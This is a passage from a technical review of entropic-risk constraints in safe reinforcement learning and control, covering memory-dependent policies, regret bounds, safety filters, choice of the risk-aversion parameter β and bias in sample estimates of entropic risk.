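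| β | Highest p | Best expected reward without memory | With memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.51 | 1 |

Memory of past costs makes no difference under an expected-cost constraint, which is the limit as β approaches 0. It matters more as β rises because a second unit of cost adds exp(β) times as much to the average exponential as the first. Driving fast therefore adds more to this average when the car has already incurred more cost. If the only aim were to minimise risk, the car could ignore past costs because they would multiply the average exponential for every option by the same factor.

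Other constraints on the distribution of a total can require memory. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that the total discounted cost exceeds a threshold, and its policies depend on information about the trajectory so far.

Singh and Kavitha study a related problem in which the dynamics are known and both the objective and the constraint are exponential. They point out that an earlier exact method adds the constraint to the state, which makes the number of states grow exponentially with episode length. They avoid this growth by considering only policies without memory.

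If such a policy changes its decisions at a single time step, the average exponential changes linearly, so linear programming can find the best change at each step. An optimal policy must solve its own linear program, but suboptimal policies can too, so the algorithm restarts from random policies to avoid settling on a poor one. It solved inventory problems with up to 1,000 decisions, and the computation per iteration grew linearly with the horizon. The delivery example suggests that restricting policies to memoryless ones can reduce the reward, although the example's objective is the expected reward, not an exponential one.

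### A running budget

Ghosh and Moharrami give the policy just enough memory by adding one number to the state. They begin with another formula for entropic risk, the optimized certainty equivalent:

R_β[C] = the smallest value, over all τ, of τ + E[ℓ(C − τ)]

Here ℓ(z) = (exp(βz) − 1)/β is the exponential disutility. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives E[exp(β(C − τ))] = 1, so the best τ is R_β[C], which makes the second term zero.

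The car starts with a budget of τ and subtracts each cost as it occurs. At the end of the episode, the remaining budget is τ − C, so ℓ(C − τ) depends only on that budget. The constraint then becomes a single penalty at the end, and for fixed τ and λ, ordinary value iteration can find the best policy for each combination of state and remaining budget. *Risk-Sensitive RL with Optimized Certainty Equivalents via Reduction to Standard RL* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) had used the same idea for problems without constraints.

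The algorithm doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start and learns them over K episodes. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions seen so far.
2. It computes the expected reward and the final charge for every state and every budget on a grid, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. It chooses the policy and the starting budget that maximise the Lagrangian, and runs the episode.
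4. It raises λ if the estimated risk exceeds d and lowers it otherwise, but always keeps λ between 0 and a cap of K^(1/4).

The cap is there because strong duality, which would normally show that λ stays bounded, may not hold. For 10,000 episodes, the cap is 10.

The bonuses in step 2 make unfamiliar actions look both more rewarding and safer than the data suggest. This optimism makes the agent explore, but an entropic filter treats uncertainty about the model in the opposite way. The method therefore suits a simulator, or a system in which early violations do little harm.

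### What the bounds guarantee

Regret is the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Violation is the sum of R_β[C] − d over the episodes. Ghosh and Moharrami prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ (G + √(H⁴S²A log(1/δ))) × K^(3/4)

violation ≤ G × √(H³S²A log(1/δ)) × K^(3/4)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and

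G = (exp(|α|H) − 1)/|α|

These were the first such bounds for an entropic constraint to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, K. The bound on the average violation per episode shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. For ordinary expected-cost constraints, the known bounds grow with the square root of K, so halving the bound on the average takes four times as many episodes.

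The factor G matters more in practice. For ten-step episodes, it is about 17 at |α| = 0.1 and 22,000 at |α| = 1. Doubling the length to 20 steps at |α| = 1 raises it to 485 million. The violation in a ten-step episode cannot exceed 10, so even if every other factor is 1, the bound at |α| = 1 gives no information until K^(1/4) is above 2,200, which takes more than 10¹³ episodes.

The theorem also assumes that some policy based only on the state and the remaining budget is optimal. Ghosh and Moharrami leave the conditions for this to future work, but a standard argument shows that it holds whenever the constraint can be met. For any policy that uses the full history, we can record how often it chooses each action for each combination of time, state and remaining budget. A policy that chooses actions with these frequencies reaches each combination as often as the original policy does, so it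 has the same expected reward and the same distribution of total cost. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses a similar argument for a related problem. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there is also a best policy among those that use only the state and the remaining budget.

Entropic risk also doesn't require the search over τ. Setting τ = d turns the constraint into E[ℓ(C − d)] ≤ 0, which is equivalent to R_β[C] ≤ d. This is an ordinary limit on an expected final charge, so strong duality does hold once the state includes the remaining budget. It is unclear whether this would improve the K^(3/4) rate, because the rate also depends on the budget grid.

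### Violations can cancel

The violation is a plain sum, so episodes with risk below the budget offset episodes with risk above it. For example, if the risk is 1 above the budget in every odd episode and 1 below it in every even episode, the total violation over an even number of episodes is zero, even though half the policies break the constraint.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this measure soft violation in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. Hard violation counts only the excesses, and it can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero. For expected-cost constraints, their paper and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* give guarantees that do not rely on cancellation. Ghosh and Moharrami leave this stronger guarantee to future work.

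Cancellation is harder to defend for entropic risk than for expected cost. If a designer picks one of the two alternating policies at random, the mixture's expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs, so it exactly meets an expected-cost budget. But the mixture's entropic risk is higher than the average of the two policies' risks, and at β = 1 it exceeds the budget by 0.43. Zero soft violation therefore doesn't show that the entropic risk constraint holds for a randomly chosen episode.

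### A small simulation

Ghosh and Moharrami tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid, training it for 15,000 episodes of nine steps each. The table converts their results to costs.

| Budget for the risk | β | Risk reached | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.8 | 0.0001 | 6.80 | 2.80 |
| 6.8 | 0.01 | 6.24 | 1.95 |
| 6.4 | 0.0001 | 6.43 | 2.24 |
| 6.4 | 0.01 | 6.20 | 1.90 |
| 6.1 | 0.0001 | 6.20 | 1.88 |
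| 6.1 | 0.01 | 6.22 | 1.92 |

They attribute the lower reward at β = 0.01 in the first two pairs of rows to greater risk aversion, but β is too small to explain the drop. For a total cost between 0 and 9, the entropic risk exceeds the mean by at most β × 9²/8, which is 0.10 at β = 0.01. An agent could choose at random between the two policies for a budget of 6.8, using the more cautious one a fifth of the time. It would earn about 2.63 and still meet the budget at β = 0.01. The algorithm found a policy that earns only 1.95, so most of the loss must come from the learning procedure.

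Both values of β are also so small that the constraint is nearly a constraint on expected cost. The simulation therefore shows that the algorithm can run and roughly meet a feasible budget, but it barely tests whether the algorithm limits rare large costs.

Larger problems require neural networks instead of tables, and the exponentials then make training unstable. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, report that existing methods for optimising entropic risk have noisy and numerically unstable updates. Their method avoids representing the exponential values directly, and it learned risk-averse behaviour in simulated robot tasks. However, it includes entropic risk only in the objective and has no constraint.

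### Limiting the risk of individual stages

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the need for memory by constraining a different quantity. They pool the costs of single steps across all times and all runs, with less weight on later steps, and limit the risk of a cost drawn from this pool. For entropic risk, with E_ν as the average over the pool, the constraint is

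(1/(1 − γ)) × (1/β) log E_ν[exp(βc)] ≤ d

The per-stage constraint penalises large costs in a single step but does not account for how costs accumulate within a run. Suppose one car scrapes the kerb at exactly one of the ten steps of every trip, and another scrapes it at all ten steps on one trip in ten. Each scrape has a cost of 1. Without discounting, 10% of each car's steps have a cost of 1, so the per-stage risks are equal. At β = 1, however, the entropic risk of the total cost is 1 for the first car and 7.7 for the second. The per-stage constraint therefore suits harm that happens in a single moment, such as a hard impact, but not harm that builds up.

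Lee and colleagues write most of their theory for CVaR, but it covers every optimized certainty equivalent. For a fixed value of the auxiliary variable t, which plays the role of τ, the problem has an ordinary reward per step. Strong duality then holds under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint strictly. To extend this to the full problem, they assume that Slater's condition also holds throughout a range of t around the best value. The range is unknown in practice, so their algorithm searches over t without a guarantee of finding that range. They leave open whether strong duality holds without this assumption.

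This difficulty does not arise for an entropic constraint with an expected-reward objective. The constraint is equivalent to E_ν[exp(βc)] ≤ exp(β(1 − γ)d), an ordinary expected-cost constraint with per-step cost exp(βc). A designer can therefore drop t and use any standard method.

Lee and colleagues tested CVaR constraints on simulated robots, adding a little random noise to every action. On four navigation tasks, they compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained without constraints.

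| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, with constraint | Reward, PPO | Reward, with constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constrained agent had no violations, but on the Button task it lost almost 90% of the reward. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes. If none of ten episodes has a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about a quarter of episodes, at 95% confidence, so these results are weak evidence about rare failures. The method is also slow because each update of λ and t requires training a nearly optimal policy.

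### Constraining the probability of staying safe throughout

If the designer only wants the system to stay out of forbidden states, the most direct constraint is

P(every state in the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) contrasts this joint chance constraint with a limit on the next state alone. The joint constraint is traditionally enforced by dividing δ among the steps. With δ = 1% and 500 steps, an equal split limits the failure probability at each step to 0.002%.

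A joint chance constraint can also create an incentive to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that steer towards failure because it saves running costs. In one simulated environment, the average cost was 16.4 for safe runs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The paper's remedy is to optimise the performance of safe runs only, which raised the average cost of unsafe runs to 6.9 and left that of safe runs almost unchanged. The averages imply that around 40% of runs were unsafe under both methods, so the remedy changed the controller's objective much more than its failure rate.

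An entropic constraint on the total cost creates less of this incentive, provided that the episode continues and costs still accrue after the first failure. If a car has already scraped one lorry, the constraint still strongly discourages scraping another, because the second scrape adds more to the exponential of the total cost than the first.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) presents a training method that can use the joint constraint and reports tests on real robots. Each update follows the reward gradient as closely as it can while keeping the policy within the constraint. With high probability, the violation during training stays below an error that depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks with more simulated episodes per update.

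In the robot experiments, the joint constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because a single yes-or-no signal per episode carries so little information. Mestres and colleagues therefore limited the expected number of unsafe steps, using a smoothed cost. If this number is at most δ, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. They also discounted the costs, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. With 500 steps and γ = 0.99, their formula raises the upper limit on the failure probability from δ to about 30δ.

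They trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid moving obstacles. On the humanoid tasks in simulation, the method violated the safety limits much less often than unconstrained PPO, and it earned a similar reward for walking. For squatting, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which depended heavily on the task. The trained policies then worked on the physical robots without further training.

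Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the required number of episodes per update. This number grows with the number of policy parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates of size at most 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires about 350 million episodes for a single update at 99% confidence. The robots' performance is therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the probability guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments.

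## Choosing the risk-aversion parameter

Every entropic constraint needs a value for β, whether it limits the next state or a whole trajectory. This value is hard to choose because β is neither a probability nor a cost. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* notes that practitioners often prefer VaR or CVaR, which are easier to interpret.

### Units

β has units of inverse cost, so multiplying all costs by ten requires dividing β by ten and multiplying the cap by ten to keep the constraint the same. The degree of risk aversion therefore depends on β times the size of the costs. At β = 0.05, a 1-in-100 chance of a crash has an entropic risk 18 times the mean cost if a crash costs 100, but only 2.5% above the mean if it costs 1.

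Adding the same amount to every cost only shifts the risk and the cap equally, so β can stay as it is.

For the next-state condition, the relevant costs are the values of V, which also depend on the discount factor γ. If the same cost recurs at every step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes V ten times as large. A designer who changes γ therefore has to choose β again, even if the immediate costs stay the same.

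### From a target probability to β

Proposition 1 gives δ = exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)). Solving for β gives

β = log(1/δ) / (ξ̄ − ξ)

For δ = 0.01, the numerator is 4.6, so β has to be 0.46 if the margin between the thresholds is 10, and 0.046 if it is 100. Cutting δ to 0.0001 only doubles the required β.

The size of β alone does not determine how strong the safety guarantee is. In their vehicle simulation, Lederer and colleagues use a β of 10, which they describe as comparatively large. The outer limit was 48.87, and the inner threshold was 48.8 when the filter knew the dynamics exactly. If the risk-averse run used the same thresholds, the margin was 0.07 and the guaranteed one-step δ was exp(−0.7), or about 50%. At the same β, a δ of 1% would require a margin of 0.46.

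### Why β and ξ depend on each other

Lederer and colleagues point out that a designer can't always pick ξ and then calculate β from the formula, because the entropic risk of the next value has to stay at or below ξ, and raising β raises that risk.

Suppose that, in the worst state of the set, a gust pushes the vehicle sideways by a distance x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the next safety value is C = x². The density of x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so computing E[exp(βC)] means finding the area under a curve proportional to

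exp(βx²) × exp(−x²/2) = exp(−(1 − 2β)x²/2)

For β below 0.5, this is still a bell curve, only wider than the original. Its area gives E[exp(βC)] = 1/√(1 − 2β), and therefore

R_β[C] = −log(1 − 2β) / (2β)

Suppose the outer limit is 10 and the target δ is 1%. At β = 0.25 the risk is 1.39, so the margin ξ can be as large as 8.61. For that margin, the formula gives β = 0.53. But at β = 0.53 the risk is infinite, so no ξ works.

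The table shows the best δ that Proposition 1 can certify at each β, using the lowest possible ξ.

| β | Entropic risk (lowest possible ξ) | Margin | Certified δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 8.88 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 8.61 | 12% |
| 0.45 | 2.56 | 7.44 | 3.5% |
| 0.49 | 3.99 | 6.01 | 5.3% |
| 0.499 | 6.23 | 3.77 | 15% |
| 0.5 | infinite | none | none |

As in the earlier Gaussian example, the guarantee improves as β increases up to a point, then gets worse. Any β between about 0.37 and 0.488 certifies a δ of 5%. No β certifies 1%, although the true probability that C exceeds 10 is only 0.16%.

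### Neurotic breakdown

At β = 0.5, the exponential of the cost grows exactly as fast as the normal density falls, so their product is constant and its integral is infinite. Control theorists call this neurotic breakdown. The term is used in the theory of linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) extended Jacobson's earlier results in that theory. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), a set of lecture notes based on Whittle's later work, describes the breakdown as the point where a decision-maker's pessimism completely overrides the known statistics of the noise.

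Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, makes the same effect easier to see with an imagined opponent. This opponent chooses a value of the noise instead of a new probability distribution, and incurs a larger penalty for less plausible values. In the example, choosing x raises the cost by x² and incurs a penalty of x²/(2β). For β below 0.5, the penalty exceeds the added cost, so the opponent does best with x = 0. For β above 0.5, the added cost exceeds the penalty, and the opponent can increase the difference without limit by choosing an ever larger x. Moehle notes that breakdown can occur even when the cost of every step is finite. A risk-seeking controller can have the opposite problem, euphoric breakdown, in which the risk falls to minus infinity.

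*Risk Sensitive Utility* works through a case with a control action. An object is a distance x from its target, and a controller moves it by u, after which noise w with variance 1 shifts it again. If the cost is half of u² + (x − u + w)², the best action for β below 1 is

u = x / (2 − β)

A risk-neutral controller corrects half the distance. As β approaches 1, the controller corrects nearly all of it, despite the high penalty on large movements. When β ≥ 1, every action has infinite risk, so the controller cannot rank them.

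Doubling the noise variance halves the critical β in this example. *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games* (Fleming, 2006) uses the same scaling, raising the risk aversion in inverse proportion to the noise variance. As the noise vanishes, the problem becomes a game against a disturbance penalized for its size. A designer with a more precise model can therefore often use a larger β.

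A safety filter can fail even when the risk is finite, because the risk has to stay below ξ̄. In the earlier braking example, 20% braking led to a next value of 5 if the road was dry (95% probability) or 11 if it was icy (5% probability). If the car could not brake any harder, the risk would reach the outer limit ξ̄ = 10 at β ≈ 3. For larger β, no action would satisfy the condition for any ξ below ξ̄.

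Lederer and colleagues say that such a critical value exists and that the control then becomes "too phobic to act". However, the critical value exists only if the set contains a state in which every action might take V above ξ̄. In the braking example, the car could also brake at 40%, which gave a next value of at most 7. The entropic risk of braking at 40% therefore never exceeds 7, and that action stays available however large β is.

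### Asking for preferences

One way to choose β is to ask which risks are equally bad. Suppose a designer decides that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash costing 100 is as bad as a certain scrape costing 1. Equating the average exponentials gives

0.001 × (exp(100β) − 1) = exp(β) − 1

which has the solution β ≈ 0.036. If the designer would tolerate only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash, β rises to about 0.065.

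A single answer from the designer determines β, and therefore every other comparison. For example, at β = 0.036, a roughly 1 in 140 chance of an accident costing 50 is as bad as the scrape. If the designer finds that too lenient or too strict, either the first answer was wrong or an exponential function does not describe the designer's attitude to risk.

This method suits a trajectory constraint whose costs represent actual harm. It is much less useful for the next-state condition, where V is a discounted sum of costs that the designer invented to mark unsafe states. People have opinions about how bad crashes and scrapes are, but not about whether a V of 8 is twice as bad as a V of 4. A target probability is a better starting point for choosing the parameter in the next-state condition.

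### Minimising δ over β and ξ

Theorem 1 uses the β and ξ that together minimise δ. (In a remark, Lederer and colleagues refer to maximising the formula for δ, which must be a slip.) For any given β, the best ξ is the lowest one allowed, which is the highest entropic risk of the next value over all states in the set. This leaves only β to search over.

That search is easy because the logarithm of δ is a convex function of β, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. In the x² example, δ is lowest at β = 0.45. Finding the state with the highest risk is difficult because the designer has to check the whole set. Lederer and colleagues suggest robust optimisation, a family of methods for constraints that must hold in every case.

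The smallest δ is not necessarily the best choice for a filter. It comes with the lowest workable ξ, so in the worst state the filter permits only actions that are at least as safe as the backup action. If a δ of 5% is good enough in the x² example, the designer can keep β at 0.45 and raise ξ from 2.56 to 3.34, which makes the filter intervene less often.

### Adapting β and ξ at every step

A fixed pair can also block actions that are safe enough. In the road example, suppose 30% braking leads to a next value of 4.5 on a dry road and 9 on an icy one. Both are below the outer limit of 10, so this action can't take the car out of the set. At β = 1, though, its entropic risk is 6.2, and the filter blocks it because the cap on risk for a δ of 1% is 5.4. At β = 2, the risk rises to 7.5, but the cap for the same δ rises to 7.7, so the action passes.

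Lederer and colleagues therefore propose a filter that chooses β and ξ anew at each step, along with the action. With u* as the task policy's action and δ_d as the target, the filter minimises

‖u* − u‖ + λ|δ − δ_d|

subject to R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ < ξ̄, with δ given by Proposition 1. The number λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with changing the action.

If the filter had to meet the target exactly, this would amount to limiting the EVaR of the next value to ξ̄, and the designer would not need to interpret β.

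With a finite λ, however, the filter can trade safety for performance. At λ = 10, exceeding the target by one percentage point counts as much as changing the action by 0.1. So if reaching 1% instead of 2% requires changing the action by 0.2, the filter will accept 2%. Lederer and colleagues recommend a sufficiently large λ but don't say how large, and they don't report a simulation of the adaptive filter. A designer who uses this filter should record the δ achieved at each step, since it may be well above the target.

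Their argument that the problem always has a solution also needs qualifying. Theorem 1 guarantees a permissible action in every state of the set, but for the theorem's δ, which may be larger than the target. In the x² example, no choice of β meets a target of 1% in the worst state.

### Trying many values

Neither the task policy nor the backup policy depends on β or ξ, so a designer can train both policies once and then run the entropic filter with many settings of these parameters.

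For a trajectory objective, each β can require a different policy, so the obvious approach is to compute the best policy for every β on a grid. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* derives how fine the grid must be to find the best Chernoff bound on the probability of a bad total. In a ten-step problem with β between 0 and 1, getting within 1% of the best bound requires computing about 500 policies.

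Most of the optimal policies computed at many closely spaced values of β would be duplicates. The paper proves that when there are finitely many states, actions and steps, only finitely many policies are optimal for at least one β. As β rises, the best policy stays the same over a whole interval and then changes at a breakpoint. In problems with randomly generated rewards and transitions, each breakpoint almost surely changes just one action, in one state at one time step.

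The paper's algorithm, DOLFIN, finds all these policies in a single run. It works backwards from the last step as follows:

1. For each state and each interval of β found so far, it computes the full probability distribution of the remaining total for every action.
2. At one value of β, it measures how much worse the second-best action is than the best. This gap gives a distance that β can move without changing the best action.
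3. It jumps ahead by that distance and repeats the calculation. Close to a breakpoint the jumps become tiny, so it switches to a small fixed step until the best action changes.

In the paper's tests, this took up to 15 times fewer evaluations of entropic risk than a plain grid with the same accuracy.

The designer can then judge each policy by whatever measure matters, such as the probability that the total cost exceeds a limit, without having to interpret β. The paper tests this on a shop that decides how much stock to order in each of ten periods. The complete set contained 20 policies. The table shows in how many cases per million the profit was at or below a given share of the best possible average profit.

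| Method | 25% of best average | 33% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the 20 policies | 13 | 84 | 3,260 |
| Policy with the best Chernoff bound | 23 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Risk-neutral policy | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Best policy with memory of past profits | 0.6 | 8 | 785 |

Choosing β directly by the probability of failure, rather than by the Chernoff bound, nearly halved that probability at the lowest threshold. A policy that depends on past profits (last row) fails about 20 times less often at that threshold. No choice of β can close this gap, because the optimal policies for entropic risk use only the current state and time. The paper reports that the gap can be insignificant in problems where rewards are rare and tied to reaching a goal.

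DOLFIN needs a finite problem with known transition probabilities, and the paper leaves unknown dynamics to future work. DOLFIN also optimises the entropic risk of a single total, so if the safety cost is separate from the reward, the 20 or so policies it finds would minimise risk rather than maximise reward within a risk budget.

### The Half-Cheetah experiment

Lederer and colleagues tried several values of β and ξ on Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot with uncertain body mass, which moves in a vertical plane using six powered joints. The robot earns reward for running fast with little effort, but the safety constraint limits its speed to 2, so reward and safety conflict.

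The safety cost is the robot's speed plus 10, so it is nonnegative unless the robot runs backwards faster than 10. The cost threshold ĉ is therefore 12, and the backup policy learns to run backwards. The added 10 raises V by 10/(1 − γ) in every state, which partly explains the high inner thresholds (605 to 615) but does not affect the margin or β.

They tested β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. For each combination of β and ξ, they simulated 100 time steps and averaged the results over five random seeds. Raising β or lowering ξ reduced both the number of speed violations and the average reward.

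These trends match the theory's predictions, but they don't show that entropic risk is better than a stricter limit on the mean. The uncertainty about the robot's mass is the same in every state, so raising β has much the same effect as lowering ξ. For example, if the next value were always normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 would be the same as lowering ξ by 1.1. The vehicle simulation is better evidence for risk aversion, because there the uncertainty was dangerous only in some positions.

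The paper also does not report the certified δ for any setting, or the outer limit and discount factor needed to calculate it. Some limits follow from the settings it does report.

| β | Margin needed for δ = 1% | δ at a margin of 12 | Effect on δ of raising ξ from 605 to 615 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 461 | 89% | 1.1 times as high |
| 0.05 | 92 | 55% | 1.6 times as high |
| 0.1 | 46 | 30% | 2.7 times as high |

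With the simple formula ξ̄ = ĉ + γ min V, the margin can't exceed 12. The risk of the next value can't be below min V, so ξ must be at least min V. The margin is therefore at most ĉ − (1 − γ) min V, which is less than 12, and even the most cautious setting would certify only a δ above 30%. Finding ξ̄ directly from the values of V in unsafe states might give a much larger margin.

The filter also used soft constraints, which put a fixed penalty on actions that broke the entropic condition instead of forbidding them, so that the robot could recover after a violation. Proposition 1 doesn't cover steps on which the filter allows such an action, so even a small certified δ would not have applied to the whole run.

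Lederer and colleagues compared the entropic filter with a predictive safety filter, which plans ten steps ahead and applies the speed limit directly, also as a soft constraint. The predictive filter had about as many violations as the entropic filter at high β, but earned less reward. They attribute the lower reward to the harder optimisation problem. The predictive filter had to search over whole sequences of actions, and it did not find equally good ones even with 100 candidates per iteration, against 10 for the entropic filter. The result therefore supports using a learned V to avoid long-range planning more than it supports any particular β. A risk-neutral filter with the same V and a lower ξ would have tested the benefit of risk aversion, but the experiment did not include one.

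## Estimating entropic risk from data

Every way of choosing β assumes that the designer can compute the entropic risk, which is rarely possible outside worked examples. The usual substitute is the plug-in estimate, which replaces the expectation with an average over N sampled costs:

estimate = (1/β) log[(exp(βC₁) + … + exp(βC_N)) / N]

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The sample average of the exponentials is unbiased, but taking its logarithm introduces bias. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of the sample average is at most the logarithm of its expected value. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, use this to show that the plug-in estimate is too low on average unless the cost is constant.

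The car that crashes on one trip in a hundred, at a cost of 100, has an entropic risk of 18.1 at β = 0.05. The table shows what a designer would estimate from 100 trips.

| Crashes in 100 trips | Probability | Estimated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 18.1 |
| 2 | 18% | 27.5 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 33.8 or higher |

The average estimate is 14.6. At β = 0.1 the true risk is 54.0 and the average estimate is 36.4, so the bias grows with β.

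Comparing the average exponential with exp(βξ), without taking the logarithm, would remove the bias but not change which samples pass the test. The problem is the 37% chance of seeing no crash.

For large N, the estimate is too low by about κ/(2βN) on average, where κ is the relative variance of the exponential:

κ = Var[exp(βC)] / (E[exp(βC)])²

For the crashing car, κ is 35 at β = 0.05, which gives a bias of 3.5. κ also determines the random error. Estimating the entropic risk with a standard error of 1 takes about 14,000 trips, compared with 99 for the mean cost.

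Samples can also lead to underestimates of entropic risk when the costs include no sudden disaster. Sadana and colleagues simulated insurers whose losses follow a gamma distribution with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.76. They drew 10,000 samples at each size, from 50 to 500 losses, and the more risk-averse insurers significantly underestimated their risk even with 500 losses. For this distribution, κ is 1.9 at β = 1 but about 200 million at β = 2, although the true risk rises only from 2.74 to 3.27.

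### Correcting the bias

The standard bootstrap estimates a bias by resampling the data. If the data contain no crashes, neither do the resamples, and the correction is zero. Sadana and colleagues therefore fit a distribution first:

1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the observed costs. The entropic risk of such a mixture has a simple formula.
2. Draw N costs from the mixture and compute the plug-in estimate. Repeat this many times.
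3. Add the median shortfall to the original estimate.

Fitting the mixture by ordinary maximum likelihood still left the correction too small in a test with 1,000 to 500,000 samples. Two alternatives give more weight to the tail. One chooses the mixture so that batches drawn from it have estimated risks similar to those of batches of real data. The other, which is simpler, fits one of two components to the largest cost in each batch. In an insurance-pricing problem, tuning the model with corrected estimates led to higher and more accurate premiums and significantly lower risk on new data.

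The correction is less useful for a safety constraint, which requires an upper confidence limit. It is designed to make the median of the estimate correct, so the corrected estimate is still too low about half the time. A smooth tail fitted to 100 uneventful trips also contains no information about a lorry that appeared on none of them.

Sadana and colleagues also consider robust optimisation, in which an opponent may alter the data. Many such methods limit only how far the data points move on average. Because entropic risk takes the exponential of the loss, the opponent could then make the risk infinite by moving a tiny share of the probability extremely far. Sadana and colleagues instead limit how far each point can move, which keeps the risk finite but does not protect against disasters farther from the data than that limit.

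### What 100 simulated models can show

Lederer and colleagues approximated the risk in their filter with 100 simulated robots. Proposition 1, however, requires the true risk, not an estimate of it, to be at or below ξ.

Suppose β = 1, ξ = 5.4 and ξ̄ = 10, and an action leads to a next value of 4 under 97% of models and 14 under the other 3%. The true risk is 10.5, so the filter should block the action. But a sample of 100 models has a 4.8% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. The estimated risk is then 4, and the filter permits an action that has a 3% chance of leaving the set, three times the 1% target.

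Searching over actions makes this worse. At each step, the experiment searched five rounds of ten candidates. If all 50 were as dangerous as this one and the filter drew new models for each, at least one would pass with probability 91%. Using the same 100 models for every candidate avoids these repeated chances of error, but if none of those models is dangerous, the filter will be wrong about all the candidates.

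The error was probably small in the Half-Cheetah experiment, because the robot's mass varied smoothly and β was at most 0.1. If the next value were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the bias would be about 0.01.

A designer can still bound the probability of leaving the set by counting failures among sampled models. If none of 100 sampled models leaves the set, the probability is at most 3%, with 95% confidence, because a higher probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Establishing δ = 1% takes 299 models without a failure, and δ = 0.01% takes about 30,000. No method can do this with fewer samples unless it assumes something about the tail. Simulating models takes only computing time, and the designer can also sample dangerous models more often and reweight the results. Either way, the conclusion holds for F but not necessarily for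 the real system.

Counting can also give an upper limit on the entropic risk if the cost lies between 0 and a known maximum M. The exponential is convex, so between 0 and M it lies on or below the straight line joining its two end points. Averaging gives

R_β[C] ≤ (1/β) log(1 + (E[C]/M) × (exp(βM) − 1))

After 299 trips without any cost, the mean cost is at most 1% of M with 95% confidence. For M = 100 and β = 0.05, the entropic risk is therefore at most 18.1, whereas the plug-in estimate is 0. Proving the same limit takes about 13,000 such trips at β = 0.1 and about 40 million at β = 0.2.

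### Where the exponential comes from

If all other trips have zero cost, a crash with cost M and probability exp(−βM) roughly doubles the average of exp(β × cost), from 1 to 2. This adds about 0.69/β to the entropic risk, but a learner sees such a crash only about once in exp(βM) trips. At β = 0.1 and M = 100, a crash on one trip in 22,000 adds 6.9 to the entropic risk and only 0.005 to the mean cost.

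These disasters also make estimation hardest. For any cost between 0 and M, κ is at most (exp(βM) − 1)²/(4 exp(βM)), or about a quarter of exp(βM), and a disaster with probability close to exp(−βM) attains this maximum. At β = 0.05 the maximum is 36.6, and κ for the crashing car is close to it.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, show that κ also governs how fast an agent can learn. They identify κ as the chi-squared divergence between the original trajectory distribution and the exponentially reweighted one. The agent has to use data with few crashes to learn about the reweighted distribution, where crashes are common.

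The proof that no algorithm can avoid the exponential uses a problem with roughly S × A × H options, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. In the risk-averse version, every option fails with a probability of about exp(−βH), except for one that fails slightly less often. To find that option, an algorithm must see enough failures to compare all the options.

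This worst-case bound depends on β times G, where G is the largest total an episode can reach. The next table compares the bound with its risk-neutral limit for the same small error.

| β × G | Episodes needed, relative to risk-neutral learning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 times as many |
| 5 | 5.9 times |
| 10 | 220 times |
| 20 | 1.2 million times |

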